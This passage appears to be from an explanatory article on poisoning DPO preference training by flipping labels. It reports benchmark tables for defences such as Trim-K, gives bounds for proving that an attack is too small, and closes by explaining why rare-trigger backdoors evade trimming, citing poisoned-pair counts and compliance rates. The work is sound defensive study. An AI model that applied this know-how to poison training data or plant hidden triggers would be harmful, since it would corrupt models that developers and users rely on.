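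Against the targeted attack, the penalty alone cut the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowered it only slightly further, to 0.118. WDPO and KLDPO did better still. Their results hardly varied between the columns, perhaps because they learn less from the preferences, which would also explain why they were among the worst when nobody attacked.

The corrected loss was easily the best method for random flips but the worst for the targeted attack, where it left the model almost four times as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO did.

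The researchers repeated the targeted attack on three datasets, using 6,000 training pairs from each. This table uses a different measure, the divergence over just the two answers in each test pair, so its figures can't be compared with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
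| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.030 |

Trim-K without the penalty did not beat ordinary DPO on any of the three datasets, including when 10% or 20% of labels were flipped. With 5% flipped, the penalty at least doubled the divergence, so the defence did more harm than it prevented. The researchers call flipping 30% of labels a severe stress test, and an attacker with a few dishonest annotators would flip a share much closer to 5%.

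They also fixed the attack at 20% and let the defender choose K by comparing the results with a model trained on clean labels, which a real developer would not have. In eight of nine runs of Trim-K without the penalty, the best choice was to drop nothing.

The proofs do not extend to neural networks, because the effect of a flip in these networks changes during training. In a preliminary test, the researchers put a network with eight hidden units on top of fixed features and flipped 30% of the labels. The divergence was 0.213 with ordinary DPO, 0.297 with Trim-K alone, 0.141 with the penalty alone, and 0.115 with both. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered the last figure to 0.106. Nobody has yet shown that the method protects a full language model.

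### Proving that an attack is too small

A developer can sometimes prove that an attacker with K flips cannot reach a particular target, however cleverly they choose them. Yang and colleagues give two tests for log-linear DPO. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at the target weights, B the longest shift that any one flip can cause, and c the greatest similarity between the directions of any two shifts, from 0 to 1. No set of K flips can cancel the gradient exactly if

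‖g‖² > B² · ( K + c · K · (K − 1) )

If B is 1 and c is 0.2, 100 flips cannot cancel a gradient longer than about 46. But c depends on the two most similar pairs in the dataset, so a single near-duplicate can push it close to 1, and real preference data often contain repeated answers.

The other test uses the spectral norm of all the shifts, ‖V‖, which measures how strongly they can combine in one direction. It rules out an attack if

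‖g‖ > √K · ‖V‖

In the invented dataset of 10,000 pairs with a single feature, lowering the weight for harmlessness to 1.10 takes exactly 500 flips. The similarity test rules out any attack with fewer than 500 flips, while the spectral test rules out only those with fewer than 25. With more varied data, the spectral test can be stronger.

Passing a test is reassuring only about the target that the developer thought of, and failing one does not mean that an attack exists. Because the calculation needs clean labels, the tests could not help someone who suspects that the labels are already false. A customer who checked their data before sending it to an outside training platform could use them to see how many flips the platform would need for a given change.

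### Why a rare trigger may survive

The tests count flips of existing pairs, but a backdoor like Rando and Tramèr's also needs new prompts. In the simple model with a separate weight for triggered prompts, the clean gradient is zero along that weight, so a test based on the gradient's length cannot rule out the attack.

Trim-K has a similar weakness. Its scores measure how different the two answers are, not how rare the prompt is, so a triggered pair with two fairly ordinary answers gets an ordinary score. The pair's effect on the gradient may be small, but no honestly labeled pair offsets it. The guarantee is weak here too, because the loss curves very little in a direction that only a few pairs affect.

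Under DPO, Sanderson and colleagues got complete compliance from their smallest model with about 850 poisoned pairs, or 2% of the data. If those pairs had typical scores, dropping the 850 highest-scoring pairs in the dataset would remove only about 17 poisoned ones. The remaining 833 would still outnumber the roughly 640 that produced 92.8% compliance.
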